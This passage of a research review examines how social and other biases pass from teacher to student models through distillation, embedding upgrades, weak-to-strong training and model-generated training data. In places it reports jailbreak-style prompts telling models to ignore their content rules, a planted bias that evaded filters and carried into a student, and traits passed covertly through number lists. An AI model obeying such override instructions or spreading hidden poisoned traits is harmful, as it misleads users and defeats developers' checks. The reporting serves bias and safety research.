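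| Qwen, 200 million to 1.2 billion parameters | Two collections of web text | 5.3–8.5% | 4.0–6.1% | 0.4% |

The choice of substitute data made little difference, which is encouraging for developers who have only a released student. But the improvements are hard to interpret because they are percentage changes in a logarithm. If the score is the log odds of the bad answer over the good one, as its direction suggests, the truthfulness repair reduced those odds by 9% to 26% in the GPT-2 students. On that reading, the repaired students still favoured false answers.

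The study tested only small students, and it measured ethics and truthfulness, not demographic bias. It reports no scores for the teachers, so it doesn't show whether distillation caused the faults. It also doesn't compare the method with a new distillation or with ordinary training on the same pairs of answers.

*BiasEdit* (2025) tested demographic bias in small models. It trains extra networks to edit a language model's weights, with one loss term that reduces stereotypes and another that protects the model's language ability. In GPT-2-medium, the edits brought the gender stereotype score to 49.4%, close to the ideal of 50%, but the score for choosing meaningful words over meaningless ones fell by 8.8 points. Without the protective term, that second score fell by 52.4 points. As with distilled encoders, a model can have a good stereotype score even when its language ability is damaged.

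Edits can also overcorrect and reverse a bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* includes safeguards against this. Without the protective term, Gemma-2b's religion score ended at 41.2%, meaning that the model favored the anti-stereotype.

### Removing stereotypes without removing knowledge

Removing all information about race or gender could prevent a model from recognising names or resolving pronouns. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) tested whether editing Gemma-2-9B could remove only its stereotypes. The researchers asked the model to assign a race or gender to names, where some knowledge is legitimate, and to professions, where the answer reflects a stereotype.

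Researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal signals into many separate features. They selected 100 features per layer, either by their estimated effect on the answer or by their correlation with demographic labels, and set them to zero while the model ran. They measured bias in the answers about professions by how far the groups' shares of those answers were from equal.

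Switching off the features with the largest effects on answers about race and names reduced racial bias by 34%, while accuracy on names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The equivalent edit for gender reduced bias by 6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 87.3% to 88.0%. Bias could therefore be at least partly separated from knowledge. On 240 sentences in which a pronoun contradicted an occupational stereotype, another gender edit raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6%.

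But the results depended heavily on which features were removed. Removing only the features that both selection methods had identified from the race and name task nearly doubled racial bias. Bias in the level of education that the model assigned to each profession, measured as departure from US employment statistics, rose by 75.5% when the removed features were selected by effect and fell by 30.7% when they were selected by correlation.

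The results also depended on the format. When the model had to write the race before the word instead of after it, all the race edits increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning reduced dialect bias when a model judged texts separately, but that bias increased for several traits, including intelligence, when the model compared texts directly. A developer should therefore test a repair in more than one format, including the one people will use.

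### Repairing the student or redoing the transfer

A new distillation costs more than most of these repairs, but it can give the student information that it lacks.

| Approach | What the developer needs | Computation | Risk from later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New last layer | Small balanced dataset | Minutes on one GPU | A new task usually requires another last layer, which discards the repair |
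| Group thresholds | Labelled data and each person's group, known or inferred | Under a minute in Delaney and colleagues' tests with up to five groups | Scores change, so the thresholds may no longer fit |
| Shubham and colleagues' update | Pairs of answers and substitute data | One update, after estimating G | Training can overwrite it |
| Switching off features | Sparse autoencoders for that model | Some extra work each time the model runs | The selected features may no longer play the same role |
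| New distillation | A suitable teacher and transfer data | A full training run | Training can overwrite it |

The last column is based mostly on how the methods work, not on experiments with repaired students. In the experiments on debiased sources described earlier, fine-tuning could undo some of the corrections, which suggests that the risk is real. A new last layer is especially vulnerable because the misleading cue remains in the embeddings, where the next classifier can use it.

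Some edits also take more computing time than one might expect. *GRADIEND* (2025) trains a small network on a language model's gradients to find and change how the model represents gender. One training run took 3.5 hours for DistilBERT and 24 hours for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Some runs failed to separate the genders, so the researchers trained three networks for each model and kept the best.

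A developer who still has a good teacher can redo the transfer without the original data, but the substitute data may work better for some groups than for others. When Lee and Lee distilled a debiased Waterbirds teacher on ImageNet photographs, the student's accuracy was 8 to 9 points below the teacher's on waterbirds but less than a point below on landbirds.

Fitting a new last layer to balanced data can help a developer choose between repairing the student and running another transfer. If the new layer classifies every group well, the student already has the information it needs. If it still does badly on a group with enough examples, the developer probably has to retrain more of the student, with or without a teacher.

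## Whether a newer or stronger model outgrows the old one's bias

Developers also build models meant to be better than their sources. A company may replace its face-recognition model with one trained on more varied photographs, or use a small model's answers to train a much larger one. The new model may avoid the old model's errors, but it still has to learn from the old model or work alongside it. Whether it inherits the old bias depends on how closely it has to match the old model, what mix of data it trains on, and how well its features separate the right answer from group membership.

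### Keeping a new model compatible with stored embeddings

A face-recognition service stores an embedding for every photograph in its collection, the gallery. To identify someone in a new photograph, the query, it computes the query's embedding and looks for the closest ones in the gallery. Two networks trained independently give the same face unrelated embeddings. Upgrading the network therefore normally requires recomputing every embedding in the gallery, which can take months.

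Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, proposed a way to avoid this. They train the new model with two classifiers:

Loss = new classifier's loss + λ × old classifier's loss

Both classifiers receive the new model's embeddings, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The old classifier is frozen, so the new model can reduce the second term only by producing embeddings that the old classifier classifies correctly. Shen and colleagues call an upgrade compatible if searching the old gallery with the new model's query embeddings retrieves the right images more often than searching it with the old model's.

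The old model's errors reach the new model through the second term. The old classifier has no weights for people missing from its training data, so Shen and colleagues can instead use the average of the old model's embeddings of each new person. If the old model confuses two people, their averages are nearly the same, and the second term pushes the new model towards confusing them too.

For example, suppose the new model alone would place two people 10 units apart, but the old model's averages for them are 2 units apart. If both terms were squared distances with equal weight, training would place them 6 units apart. Two people whom the old model also placed 10 units apart would stay 10 apart. The actual terms are classification losses, so the result is not a simple average, but people whom the old model separated poorly could still lose the most separation.

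### A new model held back on unfamiliar classes

*Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ImageNet, with an old model trained on 500 of the 1,000 classes and a new one trained on all of them. The table shows how often the closest gallery image belonged to the same class as the query.

| Query model | Gallery | Accuracy |
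|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 46.5% |
| New, trained freely | Old | 0.1% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Old | 46.9% |
| New, trained to be compatible | Recomputed | 62.4% |
| New, trained freely | Old, converted | 65.0% |
| New, trained freely | Recomputed | 68.1% |

Even with a recomputed gallery, the compatible model was 5.7 points less accurate than the one trained without the compatibility requirement. On the 500 classes missing from the old model's training data, the difference was 6.4%. Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that compatibility biased the new model towards the old one's weakness on those classes.

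But the figures suggest a broader loss. The test set has the same number of images for every class, so if both differences are in percentage points, the 500 familiar classes must have lost about 5 points too. The unfamiliar classes are also harder, since they include all the dog breeds. Repeating the experiment with an old model trained on the other 500 classes would have helped separate these explanations. The results show clearly that compatibility reduces accuracy, but they are only weak evidence that the loss depends on which classes the old model wasn't trained on. The experiment also tested kinds of object, not race or sex.

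### Converting the old embeddings instead

Ramanujan and colleagues' alternative, forward-compatible training, leaves the new model alone. A small network h converts the stored embeddings by minimising:

‖h(φ_old(x), ψ(x)) − φ_new(x)‖²

Here φ_old(x) and φ_new(x) are the two models' embeddings of an image x. The service stores a third embedding, ψ(x), as side-information with the old embedding in case a later model needs it. If the old model only had to tell red objects from blue ones, its embeddings may contain nothing about shape, and no converter could then recover it. Side-information from a network trained without labels is more likely to include shape. Without side-information, accuracy in the fifth row of the table falls from 65.0% to 61.8%.

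The new model is trained independently of the old one, so this method can't pass bias into the new model's weights. But the gallery still consists of old embeddings, and any details missing from both those embeddings and the side-information are lost. Repeated upgrades add to the loss. When Ramanujan and colleagues converted a gallery twice, from a model trained on 250 classes to one trained on 500 and then to one trained on 1,000, accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 59.9% when they converted it directly to the last model.

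*Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) combines the two approaches. It converts the old embeddings and trains the new model for compatibility, but gives less weight to images on which the old classifier was uncertain. In a search test on landmark photographs, a freely trained model scored 25.6 for ranking quality, an ordinary compatible model 24.6 and this method's model 25.0. The weights depend on how confident the old classifier was, not on whether it was right, so the method does not protect against errors the old model made confidently.

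### Women and men in a face gallery

Most research on compatible upgrades reports only average accuracy or accuracy by class. In *FastFill*, Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues (2023) also measured the accuracy gap between men and women. They trained an old face model on photographs of 500 men and 50 women, and a new one on 2,183 of each. The old model was right for 90.6% of men and 68.7% of women, a gap of 21.9 points. The new model was right for 98.3% of men and 97.1% of women, a gap of 1.2 points.

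The gap was 9.4 points when the new model searched a gallery of converted old embeddings. A service using this gallery would not have been fair even though the new model nearly was, because the stored embeddings still represented women poorly.

Jaeckle and colleagues then recomputed part of the gallery, starting with the images that were hardest to convert. To find them, they trained the converter together with a second output, σ², using this loss for each image:

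error / σ² + (1 / λ) × log σ²

The error measures how poorly the converted embedding matches the new model's. For a given error, the loss is lowest when σ² equals λ times the error, so σ² comes to predict the error. σ² can be computed from the old embedding alone, so the service can rank the whole gallery before recomputing anything. Images of women tended to rank first for recomputing. After 25% of the gallery was recomputed, the gap was as small as the new model's own. With Ramanujan and colleagues' converter and a random order, reaching that gap required recomputing the whole gallery.

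The new model in this experiment was trained independently, so the result doesn't show whether compatible training would have made it less fair to women. Neither Ramanujan and colleagues nor *Darwinian Model Upgrades* tested that.

In 2026, services often can't use compatible training. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) studies upgrades between released models, whose training the service doesn't control. One method it covers maps new queries into the old model's space and reportedly keeps 95% to 99% of the search quality of a recomputed gallery. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) also leaves the new model unchanged and adds a small adapter. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a working system that maps each new version of its embeddings back to the previous one so that other models can keep using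 them. If two people were indistinguishable in the old space, mapping better queries into it would not separate them. A high average search quality could hide this failure if it mainly affected a small group.

*RELAY* (2026) trains a new query model first and then recomputes the gallery in a single pass. This removes the old embeddings, but the query model has to work with them at first and might keep some of their weaknesses.

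A freely trained new model isn't necessarily fair either. In *DenseFace*, Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) report significant demographic bias in current face-recognition models. They found that a person's embeddings cluster more or less tightly depending on demographic attributes. Accounting for this when comparing faces reduced racial bias without retraining the model.

### Updates that undo a correction

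An upgrade can also make a model less fair. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, trained an old model on 40% of an image dataset. Then, for each group in turn, they trained a successor on the same images plus all the remaining images of that group, to imitate a company whose new data come mostly from one kind of user.

Their tests included detecting blond hair in CelebA, with groups that combine hair colour and gender. They compared ordinary training with robust training, which resembles group DRO, and with a method of their own that minimises:

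max over g of (new model's loss on group g − old model's loss on group g)

Suppose the old model's losses on two groups are 0.2 and 0.8, and the new model's are currently 0.3 and 0.7. Group DRO would concentrate on the second group because its loss is higher, while Bertran and colleagues' method would concentrate on the first because its loss has risen since the old model.

The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the four choices of extra data.

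| Old model's training | New model's training | Group that lost most | Group that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −4.7 | +7.9 |
| Ordinary | Robust | −7.9 | +53.1 |
| Ordinary | Compared with old model | −1.5 | +24.2 |
| Robust | Ordinary | −48.3 | +5.5 |
| Robust | Robust | −3.4 | +1.6 |
| Robust | Compared with old model | −1.7 | +1.3 |

The worst result came from replacing a robust model with an ordinary one. The robust model's lowest group accuracy had been 90%, compared with 37% for the ordinary old model, and the update removed most of that advantage. Even when all the additional images showed blond men, who are rare in CelebA, one group's accuracy still fell by 33.9 points. On Waterbirds, the same kind of replacement lowered the worst-hit group's accuracy by 15.1 points on average.

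Bertran and colleagues' method compares the new model with the old one, which protects existing users but can also preserve existing inequality. When the old model was ordinary, robust training raised one group's accuracy by more than twice as much as their method did, though it harmed another group more. Their method therefore suits a developer whose old model is already fair, and it requires group labels for the training data.

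### Strong students of weak teachers

In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model labels data for a stronger one already trained on much larger datasets. Researchers study it partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the student can surpass its teacher because it learns task-specific knowledge from the teacher and already has more difficult general skills that the teacher lacks.

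Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether the student also outgrows the teacher's reliance on a misleading cue. Their theory has two groups. The majority follows the usual pattern, such as cows in pastures and camels in deserts, and the minority breaks it. Two shares matter:

- ℓ is the minority's share of the labelled data that trains the teacher.
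- u is the minority's share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student.

Both models fit a linear regression to features from earlier training. Some features determine the answer, and others also depend on the group. The strong student needs fewer dimensions to describe the group. In the simplest case, the two models describe it in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. The errors are then:

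Teacher's error = s × [k + (t − ℓ)² × D]

Student's error = s × [1 + (u − ℓ)² × D]

Here t is the minority's share of the test data, so t = 0 gives the error on the majority and t = 1 gives the error on the minority. The factor s grows with the noise in the teacher's labels and shrinks as the number of labels rises. The number k is one more than the number of dimensions in the teacher's description of the group, and D measures how far apart the groups are in that description.

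Here are the errors with s = 1, k = 3 and D = 20, for a teacher whose labelled data were 10% minority.

| Model | Minority share of student's data | Error on majority | Error on minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| Student | 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student | 30% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Student | 50% | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Surprisingly, the student does best when its data have the same group imbalance as the teacher's. In this simple case, the student can't represent the teacher's group features, so it learns how the teacher behaves at the average of the student's own data and applies that to everyone. A regression is most reliable near the average of its training data, so when the group shares match, the student copies the teacher where the teacher is most reliable. Balancing the student's data moves its average towards cases the teacher rarely saw, where the teacher is less reliable.

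The student is equally accurate on both groups in all three rows, but with balanced data it is less accurate than its teacher on the majority group. If the two models represent the group in similar ways, the student can also reproduce errors that the teacher makes on one group but not the other. Its fairness then depends on the teacher's data as well as its own.

The formulas are more reliable for the direction of an effect than for exact thresholds. They account for the average position of a mixed dataset but not for the distance between its groups. For a teacher trained on balanced data, they give an error of 8 on each group but only 3 on an equal mixture, which is impossible. The theory also assumes that enough labelled data would correct the teacher, so it doesn't cover one that stays wrong however much data it has.

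### Tests on birds, faces and pets

Liu and colleagues checked the predictions with five pretrained image models, combined into ten teacher-student pairs. They froze the models' features and trained only the classifiers. Besides Waterbirds, they used two other datasets, BFFHQ and BG-COCO. In BFFHQ, 99.5% of young faces are women and 99.5% of old faces are men. In BG-COCO, 95% of cats are indoors and 95% of dogs are outdoors.

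The student's gain is its worst-group accuracy minus the teacher's. The table counts the pairs whose gain changed in the predicted direction as minority examples were added to the student's data.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: gain rose | Skewed teacher: gain fell |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The second column matters more for developers. The advice to rebalance the new data assumes that the labels are right. Here the labels came from a biased teacher, and adding more of the cases it labels badly usually reduced the student's worst-group accuracy. The exceptions are consistent with the theory, under which the best share can differ from the teacher's when the two models' features overlap.

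### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues' remedy needs no group labels. After the student has learned from the teacher, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on those, with this loss:

(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the student's probability for the teacher's label. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual loss, −log p. A larger q reduces the influence of labels to which the student gives low probability. At q = 0.7, a label given 1% probability has 4% of the influence it would have under the usual loss, while one given 90% has 93%.

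The table shows how much this raised worst-group accuracy, relative to the student before retraining.

| Dataset | Skewed teacher, balanced student data | Balanced teacher, skewed student data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 10.1% |
| BFFHQ | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| BG-COCO | 3.7% | 11.8% |

These are relative increases, so a 32.2% rise from 50% accuracy would be about 16 percentage points. Average accuracy also rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. Liu and colleagues searched for the best q and share of examples to keep, and a developer without balanced validation data might choose worse settings.

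With a skewed teacher and balanced student data, the confident examples came almost entirely from the majority. Training only on them can still help the minority, because their labels were nearly always correct and the student's own features could apply what it learned from them to the minority. DEDIER instead gives exceptions extra weight, but it relies on a debiased teacher. Under a biased teacher, the exceptions are the examples most likely to have wrong labels.

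This works only if those features keep the right answer separate from the cue. Liu and colleagues froze the features, which prevents the teacher's labels from damaging them. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that training a student's inner weights too much on a teacher's answers can make the student forget skills the teacher lacked. Prolonged fine-tuning might therefore remove a strong student's ability to outgrow its teacher's bias, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

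## What distilled generative models show

Most experiments so far concern classifiers or encoders such as DistilBERT. The language models now in use generate whole answers, and many were trained partly on text from other models. Such a student can copy a stereotype from its teacher's text, but it can also lose some of what earlier training taught it about avoiding stereotypes. Distinguishing these two causes of bias requires testing the teacher too, which the newest studies often don't do.

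### Small reasoning models with a large teacher

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers often train small reasoning models on the steps and answers of larger ones. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested four models distilled this way from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each with an instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

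The test has about 3,460 prompts. A typical one presents a stereotype, such as that rich people are smelly, for the model to agree or disagree with. Neutral prompts contain no further instructions. Untargeted adversarial prompts include an instruction to ignore the model's content rules, and targeted ones also include an instruction to hate a particular group. Each model answered every prompt five times, and another language model judged which answers were stereotyped. The table shows the percentage of stereotyped answers.

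| Model size and family | Neutral, instruction-tuned | Neutral, distilled | Untargeted, instruction-tuned | Untargeted, distilled | Targeted, instruction-tuned | Targeted, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, Qwen | 16 | 39 | 6 | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| 7 billion, Qwen | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 billion, Llama | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 79 | 22 |
| 14 billion, Qwen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 65 | 54 |
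| Average | 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.75 | 8.75 | 37.5 | 25.25 |

Kini and colleagues pool the instruction-tuned models from all three training methods they studied, which gives slightly different baselines of 4.9% and 1.8%. They compare these with the distilled models' 10.5% and 8.75% and conclude that distillation substantially increases stereotyping.

Under neutral prompts, almost all of the increase comes from the smallest model. Without it, the averages are 1.0% for the distilled models and 0.7% for the others. Under untargeted prompts, all four distilled models did worse, though three by only 1 to 4 points. Under targeted prompts, the distilled models gave fewer stereotyped answers on average, mainly because the Llama model's rate fell from 79% to 22%.

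Kini and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself, so their results show that the distilled models changed but not that they inherited bias from it. If DeepSeek-R1 agreed with 40% of the stereotypes under neutral prompts, the smallest model's 39% would look inherited. If it agreed with 1%, the smallest model's agreement must have another cause, perhaps a lost ability to reject such statements. A weak model that agrees with most statements would also score badly on this test. The instruction-tuned models aren't exact substitutes for undistilled students, because they had further training of their own.

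Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it a teacher's, seemed to raise stereotyping even more, to 14.4% under neutral prompts and 11.2% under untargeted ones. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning raises stereotyping without a teacher. The neutral average again depends on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 43%, while the other two scored almost zero. That model's results also resemble those of the distilled model of the same size under all three kinds of prompt (43%, 23% and 20%, compared with 39%, 25% and 23%), and the two 14-billion-parameter models are similarly close. These similarities would be expected if the reinforcement-learning models had started from distilled ones.

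A third method, fine-tuning on written examples of reasoning, left stereotyping under neutral prompts almost unchanged at 4.5% but raised it to 6.9% under untargeted ones. Kini and colleagues suggest that all three methods move a model away from the behaviour it learned in instruction tuning. They measured this change only in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and not on the stereotype prompts.

The written reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause the bias. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), the distilled 7-billion-parameter model answered questions that gave no grounds for choosing either person. When it reasoned first, its bias score was 6.6 and its accuracy was 84%, compared with 13.1 and 26% when it didn't. Religion was an exception, where the bias score was higher with reasoning (5.8) than without (3.0).

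### Students graded by their teacher

The *ErrOPD* experiments used teachers with a planted error and on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades each word of the student's answers. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined a fault that the teacher already had.

Yang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written solutions, using models that answer questions about images. The teacher has 8 billion parameters and the student 2 billion. On a set of geometry problems, the teacher often kept writing until it reached its output limit, and it gave a final answer only 78% of the time. The table shows results for students trained on 900 problems.

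| Model | Solutions finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 78% | 57% |
| Student before training | 65% | 37% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned on all the teacher's solutions | 69% | 44% |
| Fine-tuned on finished solutions only | 74% | 47% |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions only | 76% | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on correct solutions, then on-policy distillation | 62% | 42% |

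The last row is the most striking because the teacher's grading removed a good habit that the student had already learned. But the averages alone don't show that students inherited their behavior from the teacher, since on-policy students finished about as many solutions as the student had before training, and far fewer than the teacher.

Breaking the results down by problem gives better evidence. The teacher left 109 of the 500 test problems unfinished. The student finished 35% of these before on-policy distillation and 20% after. On the other 391, its rate rose slightly, from 73% to 75%. The overall rate barely moved, but the student's failures shifted towards the problems its teacher failed on. Yang and colleagues caution that both models could fail because a problem is difficult. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the student's drop from 35% to 20%, since the problems were the same before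 and after training, but training might affect hard problems more for some other reason.

The teacher also did poorly when it had to continue from a student's mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave it the openings of solutions that the on-policy student had failed to finish, and it completed only 16% of them, compared with about 80% when the openings came from solutions the student had finished. A teacher that seems reliable on its own answers may therefore give bad guidance on a student's answers.

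Changing the loss from reverse KL to forward KL didn't help students finish more solutions. These students already had the fault, whereas in *ErrOPD*, reverse KL protected students from an error they almost never made. Training only on the solutions that the student had finished didn't help either. On questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, on-policy distillation worked well.

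The study's experiments concern only the failures that students inherit from their teacher. They didn't measure demographic bias, although the study's ethics statement says that the students inherit the teacher's biases too. The experiments do suggest a way to look for inherited bias, by comparing the student before and after distillation, separately on the cases that the teacher gets wrong.

### Training on generated text

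Many developers use a language model to write training examples when they have too few real ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects social bias. They trained each model on text it had written itself, so the source and the target started as the same model. They left training on other models' text to future work.

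For gender, they began with 3,600 real biographies, divided equally between women and men in each of six professions. They then varied the share of generated biographies in the training data from zero to 50%. One prompt simply asked for a biography of, say, a dentist. Six others introduced bias on purpose, for instance by describing a woman and a man in the same workplace and asking for a biography of the outstanding one. After training, the models did three tasks:

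- They identified people's professions from real biographies.
- They recommended a salary for the person in each biography.
- They chose one of eight equally qualified candidates for a job, knowing only their names.

Every kind and share of generated text made Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, more accurate on men's biographies and less accurate on women's. Recommended salaries rose for both men and women, but with most kinds of text they rose more for men. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts, but reports that the effects are statistically significant.

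When the prompt didn't mention gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture, yet accuracy on women's biographies still fell. Steed and colleagues similarly found that equal numbers of women and men didn't remove a classifier's bias.

Li and colleagues also repeated the process over several rounds, each with new real biographies and 50% generated text. From round to round, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually declined for everyone. The model also chose job candidates with Arabic names less and less often.

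The direction of the effect depended on the model. Four Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, moved in men's favour, and the salary gap generally grew with model size. In a larger experiment with 89,600 biographies, GPT-4o-mini moved in women's favour, as did the distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Kini and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training for fairness had made GPT-4o-mini more likely to favour women and that its own text reinforced this. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that generated text will always favour the same group.

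They tried three remedies:

| Remedy | What it changes | Where it worked best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Adds a sentence before each generated text saying that it may contain bias | Identifying professions | Helped with hiring only slightly, and only when 5% of the text was generated |
| Masking | Hides names and cultural labels, and replaces "he" and "she" with "they" | Small shares of openly biased text | Leaves subtler patterns in place |
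| Alignment loss | Penalizes the difference between the average embeddings of real and generated text | Salaries and hiring | Did not fully correct some kinds of bias when half the text was generated |

All three reduced the drop in accuracy on women's biographies, but none worked reliably across tasks. The alignment loss also compares only averages, so it can miss differences that Jung and colleagues' MFD method would detect.

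### Whether filtering is enough

Filtering works best when a developer can recognise the fault in each example. Yang and colleagues lost accuracy by training on all the teacher's text, and recovered much of it by removing unfinished solutions, which are easy to spot. Similarly, *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) reports that selecting generated text with low toxicity made the resulting model up to 40% less toxic.

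Stereotypes are often harder to filter because they can appear only as a pattern across many texts. Suppose a teacher model writes 1,000 job references, half for women and half for men, and describes 60% of the women but only 30% of the men as "warm". No single reference is objectionable, so a filter that checks them one at a time would keep them all. A developer would have to know which differences to look for, compare the two groups, and then rewrite or reweight the references.

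Existing filters can also miss faults in individual answers. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted a non-demographic bias that escaped the filters and appeared in 69.4% of the teacher's answers and 76.9% of the student's.

Training on unfiltered generated text isn't always harmful, though. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) studied a common shortcut in judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is to check whether they share many words. It concludes that such training would probably not make models rely on this shortcut much more, but warns that other biases may behave differently.

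### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass to a student even through text that seems unrelated to it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, and fine-tune a student on the rest. Asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than before.

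In the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, the effect was strongest when LoRA's additions to the weights were of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

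Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation may not apply to those models.

Later work shows that the effect also occurs with data other than lists of numbers and in models that handle images as well as text. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), other researchers found that a preference survived faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text and passed even through text that contradicted it. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) had teachers count shapes in pictures and produce numbers in a range set by the count. Students trained on these numbers shifted toward the teachers' preferred animals by up to about 10 percentage points, and also picked up the teachers' preferences for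 faces with features such as beards or glasses.

These are not demographic biases, and none of these studies tested whether a racial or gender stereotype passes through numbers. A preference for beards comes fairly close, since it would favour men when choosing between photographs. Hatami and colleagues recommend testing the student after training, because checking its training data may not be enough. Nief and colleagues' results suggest that the test should also use the same system prompt as the finished product.

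### Evidence from real use

None of these studies followed a distilled model in use. Kini and colleagues tested models that anyone can download, and Li and colleagues simulated hiring and salary decisions. Both are closer to real use than a test of embeddings, but neither shows how often users get biased answers or how those answers affect them.

The rates also depend heavily on what people ask. If one request in 1,000 invites a chatbot to agree with a stereotype, a rise from 4.5% to 10.5% in how often it agrees would mean six more stereotyped answers in every 100,000 requests. But every request to a tool that ranks job applicants involves a judgement about people, so even a small bias could affect many of them.

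Kini and colleagues surveyed developers' own reports on their models and found that the report on the distilled DeepSeek models covered safety but not stereotyping, toxicity or privacy. The reports on several leading closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, covered stereotyping.

Wang proposes that developers publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" with each student. It would name the intended use, list the teacher's abilities that matter for it, and report which of them the student lost and why the developer considers the losses acceptable. To cover social bias in such a statement, a company could take a sample of real requests, change only the names or pronouns, and run the teacher, the distilled student and an undistilled student on both versions. A difference between the distilled student's responses to the two versions would reveal bias, and comparing it with the other two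 models would show whether the student had inherited or amplified that bias.
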